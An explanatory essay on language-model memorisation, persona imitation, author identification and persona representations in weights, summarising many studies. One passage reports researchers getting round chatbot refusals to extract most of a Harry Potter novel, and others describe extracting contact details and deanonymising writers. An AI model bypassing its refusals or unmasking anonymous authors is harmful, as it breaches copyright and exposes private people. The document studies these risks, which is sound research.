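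Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual mGPT models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights, on names, email addresses and phone numbers from their public training data in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. For email addresses, the prompts it completed correctly had an average score of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers kept only prompts with low scores, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by a digit or two.

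Given little more than a name, the mGPT models recovered at most about 0.06% of the email addresses when the prompt was in the language of the original page, and at most about 0.11% when it was in English. At least three quarters of the recovered addresses were at Gmail. The models also produced a few phone numbers, all in Russian, and each time the prompt included an email address containing the number's digits.

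Discarding the easy prompts does not prove that the model was guessing, since it might have memorised an easily guessed address. Luo and colleagues provide better evidence by repeating the test on 16,826 cases that were not in the training data. At each level of help from the prompt, the models succeeded about as often on these cases as on the training data, so memory explains very little of their success.

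This finding may not carry over fully to other models. The largest mGPT model is small by current standards and spreads its capacity over 61 languages, and the contact details came from the web, with no control over the number of copies. Under the controlled conditions of Hubble, models clearly memorised email addresses. For heavily copied biographies, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right address from fifteen deliberately similar ones 86% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) also reports widespread exact repetition of personal information by Pythia-6.9b, another open model, from prompts of only ten tokens. Such short prompts leave less room for the answer to leak, though they can easily include a name. The results are compatible if models memorise contact details that appear often in their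 training data, and if earlier counts mixed these with many good guesses.

### A novel without its novelist

A model couldn't reproduce a whole book by guessing. Cooper and colleagues measured how much of 200 books they could extract from 14 open-weight models by prompting with short passages from every part of each book. They extracted hardly any of most books from most models. Across a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised an average of about 0.6% of the sampled passages.

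But the same model had memorised George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely. About 91% of the Harry Potter text lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in a hundred attempts, and 43% in passages that it would reproduce at least half the time. Starting from the novel's first few words, Cooper and colleagues generated nearly the whole book in order. Richard Kadrey was one of the writers who sued Meta, and Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of his fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* from any model. For a novel published after Llama's training ended, they found only the copyright notice and some well-known quotations. The most likely match in the novel's own prose had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion.

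Commercial chatbots have filters and refusals on top of the model, and Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, wanted to know whether books would still come out. They tested four models from 2025. Two continued the books when asked, and the researchers had to get round refusals in the others. They recovered these shares of the first Harry Potter novel, counting only long runs of nearly exact text:

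| Model | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so these results can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and its 4% may reflect that refusal more than what its weights contain. For most other books, the share was 10% or less. The attempt failed on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a less famous historical romance, and for a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained.

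On the retrieval view, these results establish that several models contain the Harry Potter novel. They are much weaker evidence that the models contain J. K. Rowling's persona. A novel consists of what its narrator and characters say, so being able to recite every slogan in *1984* does not give a model Orwell's opinion of anything. To recite a book, a model only has to continue sentences the author wrote, whereas a persona has to handle subjects the author never addressed.

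What a model recalls does not match up very well with who wrote it either. Cooper and colleagues found that how much a model had memorised differed even between books by the same writer, such as Ta-Nehisi Coates. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, could complete four short stretches of it. These included verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, which Coates quotes, so a test for Coates's writing would have picked up other people's words.

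*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) reports that fine-tuning models on Haruki Murakami's novels made them recite long stretches of books by more than thirty unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on other real books had much the same effect, so the fine-tuning did not release a store of text specific to Murakami. Although a fine-tuned model is usually no evidence about the general model it started from, this result is an exception, because Murakami's novels could not have supplied the other authors' sentences.

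Tests for exact text can also miss what a model has learned from a book. When asked to continue George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a version of the scene with the same knight and the same pale figures among the trees, but in different words, so it scored zero. The model had clearly learned the scene, but the score doesn't show whether it had learned anything about how Martin writes.

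### FloodBassoon371

Chat logs are better than novels for studying personas because the speakers talk about themselves. The chats that Wei and colleagues used come from an older dataset in which paid volunteers chatted while playing a character described in a few sentences. One volunteer's character was an amazing dancer with long blonde hair who cannot stand country music. In the chat, the volunteer calls dancing a ticket to fame and says "yuck" to dancing to country music. Wei and colleagues gave each speaker a random username, in this case FloodBassoon371, and put the chats into the training data without the character descriptions.

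The researchers then tested whether a model that had memorised what someone said had also learned who was speaking. In one test, they gave the model a username and ten descriptions, one of them correct, and took the description it assigned the highest probability as its choice. In the reverse test, they gave it one description and ten usernames.

| Given | To find | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
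| Username | Description of the speaker | About 10% | 10% |
| Description of the speaker | Username | 34% at best | 10% |

So although the models had memorised the chats, the name, which is the key a persona needs, did not retrieve the speaker's description. The models showed some connection between the two only when the test ran from description to speaker. The 34% comes from the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, for chats that appeared 64 times. It is the best result from many combinations of model, number of copies and prompt wording, so it somewhat overstates how well the models did overall.

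The difference may arise because the ten descriptions vary in how ordinary they sound. A model may assign a higher probability to "I have two dogs" than to a true but unusual description, whatever the username. Comparing ten usernames for a single description avoids this problem because only the username changes. Wei and colleagues tried to adjust for how ordinary the descriptions sound in the tests, but such adjustments are never perfect.

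A model could reach even the 34% without holding much of a persona. The chat and the description both mention dancing and country music. A model that had only linked the username with those two subjects could therefore choose correctly without knowing how the speaker would answer a question about, say, ballet lessons for children.

Wei and colleagues also found that the better a model had memorised the chats, the lower the probability it assigned to true descriptions of the speakers. This makes sense if seeing a username before the same lines 64 times trains the model to expect only those lines after it, making any other sentence less probable, even one that describes the speaker accurately. In that case, strong verbatim memory would work against holding a persona.

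This is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether a model retains a person from their chats, but it has limits. The chats are short, the speakers were acting, and each speaker has only one conversation, which is repeated. The models are also far smaller than commercial ones. Wei and colleagues treat their results as a minimum because a better prompt might extract more. They tested for speakers' tastes and facts about them, but not whether the models could write like FloodBassoon371.

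### Who comes with their text

For famous people, recall and persona probably do occur together. A model that can reproduce a Harry Potter novel was very likely also trained on thousands of pages about Rowling, including interviews and arguments about her views, which can supply information about her that the novel leaves out. Both recall and persona depend on how much text by and about the person is on the web, but recall does not produce the persona. Recall is therefore a rough sign that a model may hold more of the person, and the rest must be tested separately.

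Fame seems to matter mainly because it leads to more copies of a text. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and obscure old books equally often, the smaller models memorised both about equally well, and the larger ones remembered the popular books only slightly better. Someone can therefore have a heavily copied text without the other things fame brings, as Orrock does with her sentence about the bus shelter.

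If a private person's messages or contact details appear on only a page or two of the training data, the model will usually contain neither extractable text about them nor their persona. If it gives the right email address or nationality for such a person, guessing is the first explanation to rule out. A correct guess can still cause harm, because a stranger can write to the address whether the model guessed it or memorized it.

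It is hard to tell whether a model holds the persona of a prolific but little-known writer. Orrock's nine hundred columns appear about once each in the training data, and a recall test would probably find almost none of them. But they are all different texts under one name, and the results with reworded biographies suggest that variety helps a model connect material to a name. The comparison is imperfect, because the biographies repeated the same few facts up to 256 times, whereas her columns rarely repeat a fact. They do repeat her manner every week, but none of these experiments measured whether a model can connect a manner to a name.

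Hubble's design would allow this test. Researchers could invent a columnist and add several hundred different columns under her byline to one model's training data but not to another's. They would keep her columns on a few subjects out of both. They could then give each model her name and one of the held-back subjects, and ask readers which result sounded more like her.

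## How faithfully can a model speak as a particular person?

Researchers can ask a model to speak as a real person and compare the result with what that person said or wrote. Scores vary widely between studies, largely because the models had different information about the person. Some had only a name, some had a two-hour interview in the prompt, and some had been trained on everything the person had published. If a model predicts 70% of a woman's survey answers, judging that score also requires knowing how many a stranger would predict and how many she would repeat if asked again two weeks later.

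### A name against a hundred past answers

For *InterviewSim*, Li and colleagues collected 23,536 interviews with 1,000 public figures. Their main experiment used 100 of these people, each with more than 1,000 recorded answers. They set aside the newest fifth of each person's interviews, took 30,355 questions from those interviews, and had GPT-4.1 answer them. The simplest prompt contained only the person's name, the question and an instruction to speak as that person. Another version added a Wikipedia profile, and a third replaced the profile with the person's 100 past answers to the most similar questions.

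Three other models then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well its content matched the real one. Name prompts averaged 3.27 with GPT-4o as the judge, 2.21 with Claude and 2.60 with Gemini, where 2 means limited overlap and 3 means some overlap with important information missing. The Wikipedia profile changed these averages by at most 0.04, most likely because GPT-4.1 already knew these people's biographies. The past answers helped more:

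| Questions | Gain over a name prompt (GPT-4o / Claude / Gemini as judge) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.25 / 0.40 / 0.35 |
| About the least interviewed third | 0.26 / 0.37 / 0.37 |
| About the middle third | 0.21 / 0.36 / 0.29 |
| About the most interviewed third | 0.24 / 0.40 / 0.31 |
| From interviews before GPT-4.1's training cutoff | 0.52 / 0.61 / 0.70 |
| From interviews after the cutoff | 0.21 / 0.36 / 0.28 |
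| Least like any earlier question | 0.15 / 0.24 / 0.14 |
| Most like an earlier question | 0.45 / 0.67 / 0.65 |

A gain of a third of a point is reliable over thousands of answers but hard to notice in a single answer. When people compared two answers that a judge had scored one point apart, they preferred the higher-scored one only 45.6% of the time.

Past answers added about as much for the most famous group as for the other two, even though the weights should already hold more about the most famous people. But the three groups cover a narrow range of fame. Even the least interviewed of the hundred people had over a thousand answers on record, so the result is weak evidence about anyone like Orrock.

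Past answers added roughly twice as much for interviews from before GPT-4.1's training cutoff, at the beginning of June 2024, as for later ones. If name prompts worked by reciting interviews from the training data, past answers should have added less for the older interviews, the only ones that data could include. This is evidence against recitation, but fewer than a tenth of the questions come from before the cutoff, and many of those may concern people who have given few interviews since.

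How faithfully a model speaks as someone depends more on whether the question resembles ones they have already answered than on how famous they are. A singer who has described her first concert in forty interviews will probably describe it the same way in the next one, so a model with that story in its prompt needs little other information about her. With GPT-4o as the judge, ten well-chosen past answers scored slightly higher than a hundred random ones (3.46 against 3.38). Past answers helped much less on unfamiliar questions, where a persona would have to generalise.

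Li and colleagues also had the judges infer each person's personality from their answers, rating five traits as low, neutral or high. Calling every trait neutral would score at least 50% on their scale. Name prompts scored 71 to 79%, and prompts with past answers 76 to 84%. The real people's earlier and later interviews agreed 89% of the time, which is about the best an imitation could do. Name prompts therefore came fairly close to that limit, but an imitation of a generic celebrity might score nearly as high, since people who give hundreds of interviews tend to be talkative and agreeable in them.

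The experiment did not test a prompt with an invented name and the same occupation, which would have shown how well a model can score by imitating a generic celebrity. Indirect evidence suggests that models can score well by guessing. Given only a name, Qwen3-8B, which is too small to store many facts about individuals, answered 74.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 85.9% for GPT-4.1. The imitations also contradicted people's known values in under 3.5% of answers, but contradicted basic facts such as their education or background in 16 to 23%. Models probably don't understand people's values better than their schooling. It is more likely that public figures express similar values, which a vague answer about hard work and family rarely contradicts.

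Training a separate Qwen3-8B adapter for each of the hundred people raised the match in personality from 74.8% to 77.8%, so a reader who judged by tone would have thought the imitation had improved. But contradictions also rose, from 14.7% to 16.6%.

### Friends and strangers

A private person is a cleaner test, because their messages were probably never in a general model's training data. Guo and colleagues built five imitations of a volunteer from a ten-year archive of the volunteer's 72,652 messages. They used Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, with fine-tuning, retrieval of old messages, or both. Judges ranked the volunteer's real reply to a question and the five imitated replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. A judge guessing at random would rank the real reply first one time in six.

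Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers who had read a short profile covering the volunteer's education, work and demographic details. The friends picked the real reply most often, while the strangers preferred replies from a model that had old messages in its prompt but no fine-tuning.

The difference makes sense because only the friends knew how the volunteer writes. When asked whether they preferred big or small cities, the volunteer wrote "Big cities" and gave a short reason. The imitation without fine-tuning also leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted to slow down and enjoy a small town. A stranger may well find the second reply more thoughtful and so more human, but a friend knows that the volunteer doesn't write like that. Strangers can judge only whether a reply sounds like *some* person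 with that profile, so their votes measure how plausible the imitation is and are little help in judging how closely it matches the volunteer.

Fine-tuning mainly supplied the volunteer's tone and retrieval mainly supplied their opinions, so combining the two worked best. The combination beat retrieval alone in 69% of direct comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61%.

A model can still sound convincing when its answer is wrong. When asked about favourite films, three models gave natural-sounding replies that described different tastes. The fine-tuned model named mysteries and science fiction, the model with retrieval named action and fantasy, and the combined model named science fiction such as *Interstellar*.

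Adding messages from up to about eight years back increased the imitation's word overlap with the real replies. Adding even older messages made little further difference, then reduced the overlap slightly. People change, so a model trained on all eighteen years of Orrock's columns might produce an average of how Orrock wrote over that time, which would differ from how Orrock writes now.

The study used one volunteer, a small model and twelve judges. Every imitation had access to the archive, so the study cannot show how a generic reply would have fared. Surveys of larger groups include that comparison.

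### A thousand interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on topics from childhood to politics. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire on attitudes, and took it again two weeks later. In the latest version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's answers from different amounts of information about them.

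| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with the person's demographics (age, sex, race and so on) | 60.4% |
| Model with a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

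An earlier version of this study became known for its 85% figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this relative score was the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Predictions based on demographics alone scored about 70% on the same scale. Dividing by people's consistency is fair, since no model should predict someone better than they predict themselves, but it makes weak predictions look strong. In the new figures, always choosing the most common answer would score 59.3 ÷ 79.5 ≈ 75%, without any information about the individual.

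A more informative measure is how much of the gap the model closes between always guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency. A model given the interview closes (69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 50% of that gap. A model given both the interview and the survey closes about two-thirds, and one given only demographics closes about 5%.

The interviews made the predictions more specific to each person as well as more accurate. When a model was given only demographics, its predictions matched the person's answers 61% of the time and those of a model given no information about the person 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, its predictions matched the person's answers 73% of the time and the uninformed model's 64% of the time.

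Very little of this improvement came from the way people talked. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary reduced the improvement by only 0.7 percentage points, and randomly deleting four-fifths of the transcript reduced it by 2.3. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions, and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten more. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no boss. Such inferences combined general knowledge from the model's weights with details about the person from the transcript.

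More information about participants didn't improve every kind of prediction. In games where they divided real money, predictions from interviews and surveys were no better than predictions from demographics, and neither was more accurate than assuming that everyone would make the average choice.

A Columbia-led team found still smaller gains. Their dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, including personality tests, reasoning problems and economic choices. "Digital twins" with a person's answers in the prompt predicted withheld answers with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, but the test had no demographic baseline. Peng, Gui and colleagues added one in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They invited the same people to nineteen new studies and compared their responses with those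 of their twins on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. This measure is forgiving, because if people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, always choosing the midpoint would be off by a quarter of the scale on average and score 0.75. The correlation is more revealing because it measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. Adding the 500 questions to demographics did raise the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20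 means that the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.20² = 0.04).

The two projects disagree less than their headline results suggest. Personal material in a prompt helps most when it comes close to answering the question. Park and colleagues got their gains on questions about politics, religion and family, which the interviews and surveys had covered. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects far from their personality tests and reasoning problems, and Park and colleagues' money games were similarly far from what people had said in interviews. Li and colleagues' results on public figures also fit this pattern. Differences between the models may explain some of the disagreement, since Park and colleagues' latest results come from a much newer model.

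Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and survey answers, then gave it the interview and survey of someone it had not trained on. Its accuracy was 75.2%, the highest of any method in the study. Training on other people had made the model better at imitating this person, which is a good reason not to take an accurate imitation as proof that the weights contain the person.

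### The voice of a novelist, the voice of a blogger

A model can predict a person's opinions without sounding like them. The most careful comparison of style is Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, in which 28 expert and 516 general readers judged imitations of fifty prize-winning authors. The human imitators had the same excerpts and style notes as the prompted models. The experts chose a prompted model's excerpt over a human imitator's a little under 30% of the time, and a fine-tuned model's 74% of the time. The fine-tuned models, which covered 30 of the authors, came out ahead for 29 of them.

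The general readers had no clear preference when the models were only prompted, but they also barely agreed with one another (0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they may have been unable to tell. Their judgments, like those of the strangers in Guo and colleagues' study, are a poor test of fidelity.

The experts may have changed their minds because fine-tuning taught the models each author's voice, or mainly because it removed the chatbot's own. A detector of AI-generated text flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the prompted excerpts were full of clichés that experts disliked. Fine-tuning on almost any good novelist might have removed those clichés. One could test this by asking the model trained on Annie Ernaux to imitate Han Kang, and seeing whether readers preferred the imitations by the model trained on Han Kang.

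The chatbot's voice persists when it plays a persona. In a simulated social network, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, could tell from wording alone which of several models had written a post 92% of the time, but which persona it was playing only 33% of the time. These personas belonged to AI agents, not real people, but *PersonalBench* (2026) found something similar with real authors. When models were given samples of an author's writing and told to match the style, their imitations resembled one another enough to give each author a recognisable character. The imitations were much harder to match to the author's real writing, with a score of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

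Ordinary writers are even harder to imitate when they write informally. In their study of everyday writers, Wang and colleagues also used a second classifier to judge whether an imitation and the real text had the same author. For blog posts, about 17 to 21% of imitations passed this test, compared with 8 to 10% when the models had no samples of the writer's work. The classifier was right about genuine blog posts 91% of the time. For office emails, 96% of imitations passed, but so did 85% of texts written without samples, which suggests that office emails are much alike whoever writes them. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

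How easily a model can imitate a writer may depend more on the writer's consistency than on their distinctiveness. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that how consistently an author wrote was the best predictor of how well models could mimic them, while how unusual their style was did not predict it reliably. If so, a weekly columnist with fixed habits would be a good target for imitation, even if her habits were ordinary.

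Some of the difficulty comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, treat a model before that stage as a mixture of possible speakers. In simplified form,

p(reply | conversation) = Σ p(reply | speaker, conversation) × p(speaker | conversation),

where the sum runs over all the kinds of speaker the model can represent. At the start of a conversation many speakers are possible. Each line a person writes makes some of them less likely, until the model is continuing in a manner close to that person's. On this account, twenty of Orrock's columns in a prompt would narrow the mixture to someone very like her, even if the model had never processed a word of hers. Assistant training then pulls the replies back towards a single voice.

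Kang and colleagues compared models before and after assistant training on five conversation datasets. Before the training, the models predicted people's next messages better and produced more varied ones. This supports the view that assistant training narrows the range of voices, but it doesn't show that a model can identify the right individual from a few lines of dialogue. Prompting a chatbot with a person's name may therefore reveal less than its weights contain.

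### Naming the author of an anonymous review

Models have become very good at the reverse task, identifying a person from their writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who had written it, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. Those reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them. It also found the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

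The name is not in the prompt, so the link between a way of writing and a name must be in the weights. Accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing was in the training data, and a model's stated familiarity with someone predicted whether it could identify their writing. This is strong evidence that general models contain information specific to many individuals who are not famous. The subject of a review helps identify the reviewer, since few people are qualified to review a given paper, but subject alone rarely narrows the candidates to one person.

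Individual writers have reported the same thing. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words of an unpublished political column, and from a school progress report, a kind of writing she had never published. Its explanations were often nonsense. It could not identify her friends who publish little, but when given a message from a private chat group, it guessed members other than the writer, including Piper. Friends pick up one another's habits, so the model had apparently recognized the writer's circle of friends without being able to identify the writer.

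Much less prominent people can be recognisable too. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) wrote two new paragraphs touching on Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had hardly ever mentioned online, and Claude reliably named him. But the follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.8 refused far more often and never named the post's author when it did guess, though one commenter said the same model had identified them. The newer model may have lost the ability, or it may have been trained not to use it.

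Recognising someone takes much less information than imitating them. Suppose a model has narrowed the author of an unsigned column down to a thousand equally likely columnists, including Orrock, and has learned three of her habits: she opens with the weather, puts her best joke in brackets, and ends on a question. If each habit is ten times as common in her columns as in other people's, and they occur independently, then finding all three multiplies the odds that she is the author by 1,000. This raises the odds from 1:999 to about even. A fourth such habit would raise the probability to about 91%. But a column written from those four habits alone would be a caricature. A faithful imitation also has to match her vocabulary, rhythm and views, and everything else a friend would notice if it were wrong.

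A model that can identify an author from their writing can't necessarily write as that author when prompted with the name. In the Hubble experiments, models could sometimes infer a username from the speaker's description, but not the description from the username.

Part of the gap may exist because the imitation studies used older models. Chakrabarty and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues tested imitation with models from 2024 and 2025, while the recognition results come from 2026 models. A model that can recognise thousands of Reddit users may also imitate people better than GPT-4o did.

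### Who is already in the weights

A model's weights alone can supply a much-interviewed public figure's biography, a rough version of their manner of speaking, and the opinions they have often repeated. That is enough for a passable interview and probably enough to deceive a casual reader. It is not enough for questions the person has never answered, and the failures are hard to see because the answers remain plausible. The imitations of a celebrated novelist's prose that won over expert readers came from fine-tuning on the novelist's books.

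The survey participants and the volunteer with ten years of messages are at the other end. The model's weights supplied general knowledge of how people talk and which characteristics tend to occur together, while the information about each individual came from the prompt or the fine-tuning data. Someone who wanted to keep a model from speaking as that volunteer would need to protect the message archive.

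Orrock falls between them. She has published about 630,000 words under her own name, far more than many people who post regularly on Reddit, and a model from late 2026 may well be able to name her from an unsigned column, especially one about hedges. In that case the weights would hold something specific to her that came from her data, contrary to the patterns view. That would not show that a model given only the name "Wendy Orrock" could write a column her friends would accept as hers. A tester could find out by running the name-versus-description comparison on writers whom a model already recognises from new text.

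## Is a persona a separate part of the weights?

A model's ability to identify Orrock as the author of an unsigned column might depend on one part of its weights, which an engineer could find and delete. It might instead be spread across weights that the model also uses for thousands of other writers. Researchers have found several kinds of structure inside models that they call personas, but hardly any of these correspond to a real individual.

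### Activations and directions

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers its units calculate as they process text, change with every prompt. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer processes the output of the layer before it. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers for every token.

A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across a layer's activations. To find one for nervousness, a researcher has the model write some nervous replies and some calm ones, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the calm average from the nervous one. Suppose a layer had only three activations, averaging (2, 5, 1) for nervous replies and (2, 1, 3) for calm ones. The difference, (0, 4, −2), is the direction for nervousness. The researcher can then measure how strongly a new reply's activations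 point in that direction. Adding the direction to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering, should make the reply more nervous.

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced "persona vectors", which are directions of this sort. Despite the name, each one represents a trait, such as sycophancy, evil or a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues add that the direction for evil breaks down into smaller patterns for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. These patterns also respond to such material in pre-training text.

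Traits are not cleanly separate. When *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model towards nervousness, the model's carelessness also increased, by 18% as much as its nervousness did. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found signs that trait directions partly overlap with whatever makes a model refuse harmful requests.

### Nihilists, consultants and ghosts

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for where models distinguish fourteen kinds of outlook: five personality traits, five ethical theories and four political positions. They fed three models statements that fitted each outlook and statements that did not, all written by another language model, and compared the activations. The two sets separated widely only in the final third of the layers. The researchers then searched the last layer of Llama 3 for the activations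 that best marked each outlook. Out of 4,096, they found:

| Group | Shared by every outlook in the group | Unique to one outlook in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical theories | 719 | 15 to 57 |
| Political positions | 386 | 84 to 227 |
| Personality traits | 312 | 62 to 209 |

Even a type as broad as the moral nihilist therefore has few activations that are not shared with the other ethical theories. These models were also reading statements rather than speaking as a persona, so the activations may partly reflect a sentence's meaning rather than a speaker's character.

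In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three larger open models play 275 characters, including consultants, bards, ghosts and a hive. The models answered 240 questions as each character, under five different instructions. The researchers discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role, and averaged the activations over the rest to get one or two points per character. They then looked for the directions along which these points differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation.

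The most important direction had bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' usual assistant manner was close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues call the difference between the assistant's average and the characters' average the Assistant Axis. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen 3 32B was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo.

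Two of the model families had versions without assistant training. Steering those versions towards the assistant end produced more text in the voice of therapists, consultants and other helpful people, so assistant training had apparently built on human types that the models already represented. The personas are social types and invented creatures, so the point for "consultant" does not represent any particular consultant.

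### Cutting a character out of the weights

A direction changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, tried to find personas in the weights themselves. A subnetwork is what remains of a model after somebody switches off some of its connections. They isolated one for each persona without any further training:

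1. Collect calibration data, meaning examples of how the persona responds. They used 128 samples.
2. Run these through the model and record the average size of the activation that reaches each connection.
3. Score each connection by multiplying the size of its weight by that average.
4. For each unit, keep the highest-scoring connections, for example the top 40%, and set the rest to zero.

A weight of 0.5 that receives an average activation of 0.2 scores 0.1. It ranks below a weight of 0.1 that receives an average activation of 3, which scores 0.3. Another persona's examples produce different averages, and so a different mask, which is the list of connections to keep.

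Ye and colleagues tested traits such as seeking power or wealth, the sixteen Myers–Briggs personality types, and fictional characters from scripts including *Friends* and *Sherlock*. None of the personas was a real individual. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B on some of the tests, taking the best mask for each:

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | *Sherlock* | *The Merchant of Venice* |
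|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt describing the persona | 45.5% | 47.5% | 42.1% | 41.7% |
| Examples retrieved into the prompt | 52.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Mask | 60.5% | 69.5% | 63.2% | 70.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.5% | 71.5% | Not reported | Not reported |

The masks beat prompting throughout, but the results for fictional characters call for caution. The percentages for *The Merchant of Venice* all fit a test of 24 questions, which would mean the mask got 17 right and the prompt 10. Llama 3 8B and the older Llama 2 13B also have identical prompting scores, to two decimal places, on all five scripts. Two different models would very rarely match that closely, so there may be an error in the baseline.

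The claim that the model already contained these personas as separate parts is harder to support. The masks for introverted and extraverted types differed by only 1.34% on average, and those for some other opposites by about 0.75%. Ye and colleagues reduced the overlap with a second method, which assigns a connection to one of two opposing personas and bars the other from using it. This improved most scores, but the method created the separation, so it isn't evidence that the model had already kept the two personas apart.

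They also took a model with the mask for one personality type and restored its original connections one layer at a time. Restoring part of one early layer shifted scores on all four Myers–Briggs scales, while restoring part of a later layer mainly shifted one. This is decent evidence that the masked connections affect behaviour and that a personality type has no single location.

The mask also doesn't meet the requirement of a short key, because it depends on examples of the persona. The *Sherlock* score rose from 39.7% with five examples to 50.8% with a hundred. The model may contain the persona only in the sense that the right examples can be used to produce it. A good control would be a mask for a character whom a novelist invented after the model's training ended. If that mask worked as well as the one for Dr Watson, it would show that masking can produce personas the model didn't already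 contain, and the experiment would be weak evidence about which ones it did.

### From traits to one person

Suppose a model represents Orrock as a sum of directions:

Orrock = a₁ × dry humour + a₂ × impatience with committees + … + r.

The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on measure how much of each trait she has, and r is whatever the shared traits leave out. If r is close to zero, no direction belongs to her alone, and removing the "dry humour" direction would also remove that trait from every other dry writer. Her name could still evoke her persona if the weights connect "Wendy Orrock" with the right amounts of each trait and with stored facts such as the quarrel in 2014.

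A handful of traits is not enough to specify one person. Five traits with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or about 33 million living people per combination. Kang and colleagues point out that two runs from the same short description will often produce contradictory details, because each run in effect describes a different person who fits it. They recommend using a long life story to hold a model to roughly one person.

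It is also unclear how well traits can be combined. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one study in which adding directions worked when they were nearly perpendicular, and another in which the directions for the five main personality traits depended on one another. Ye and colleagues combined a mask for introversion with one for thinking over feeling. The thinking score rose from 8 to 10, as intended, but the untargeted score for sensing over intuition rose by as much.

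We would expect this kind of overlap because of how models save space. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Among 100,000 directions chosen at random, there is about a 90% chance that every pair lies within six degrees of perpendicular. A model can therefore represent many more features than it has units, as long as only a few are active at a time. Researchers call this superposition. Each unit takes part in many features, so switching off one unit slightly damages all of them. A feature for Orrock could therefore exist without any weight being used only for her.

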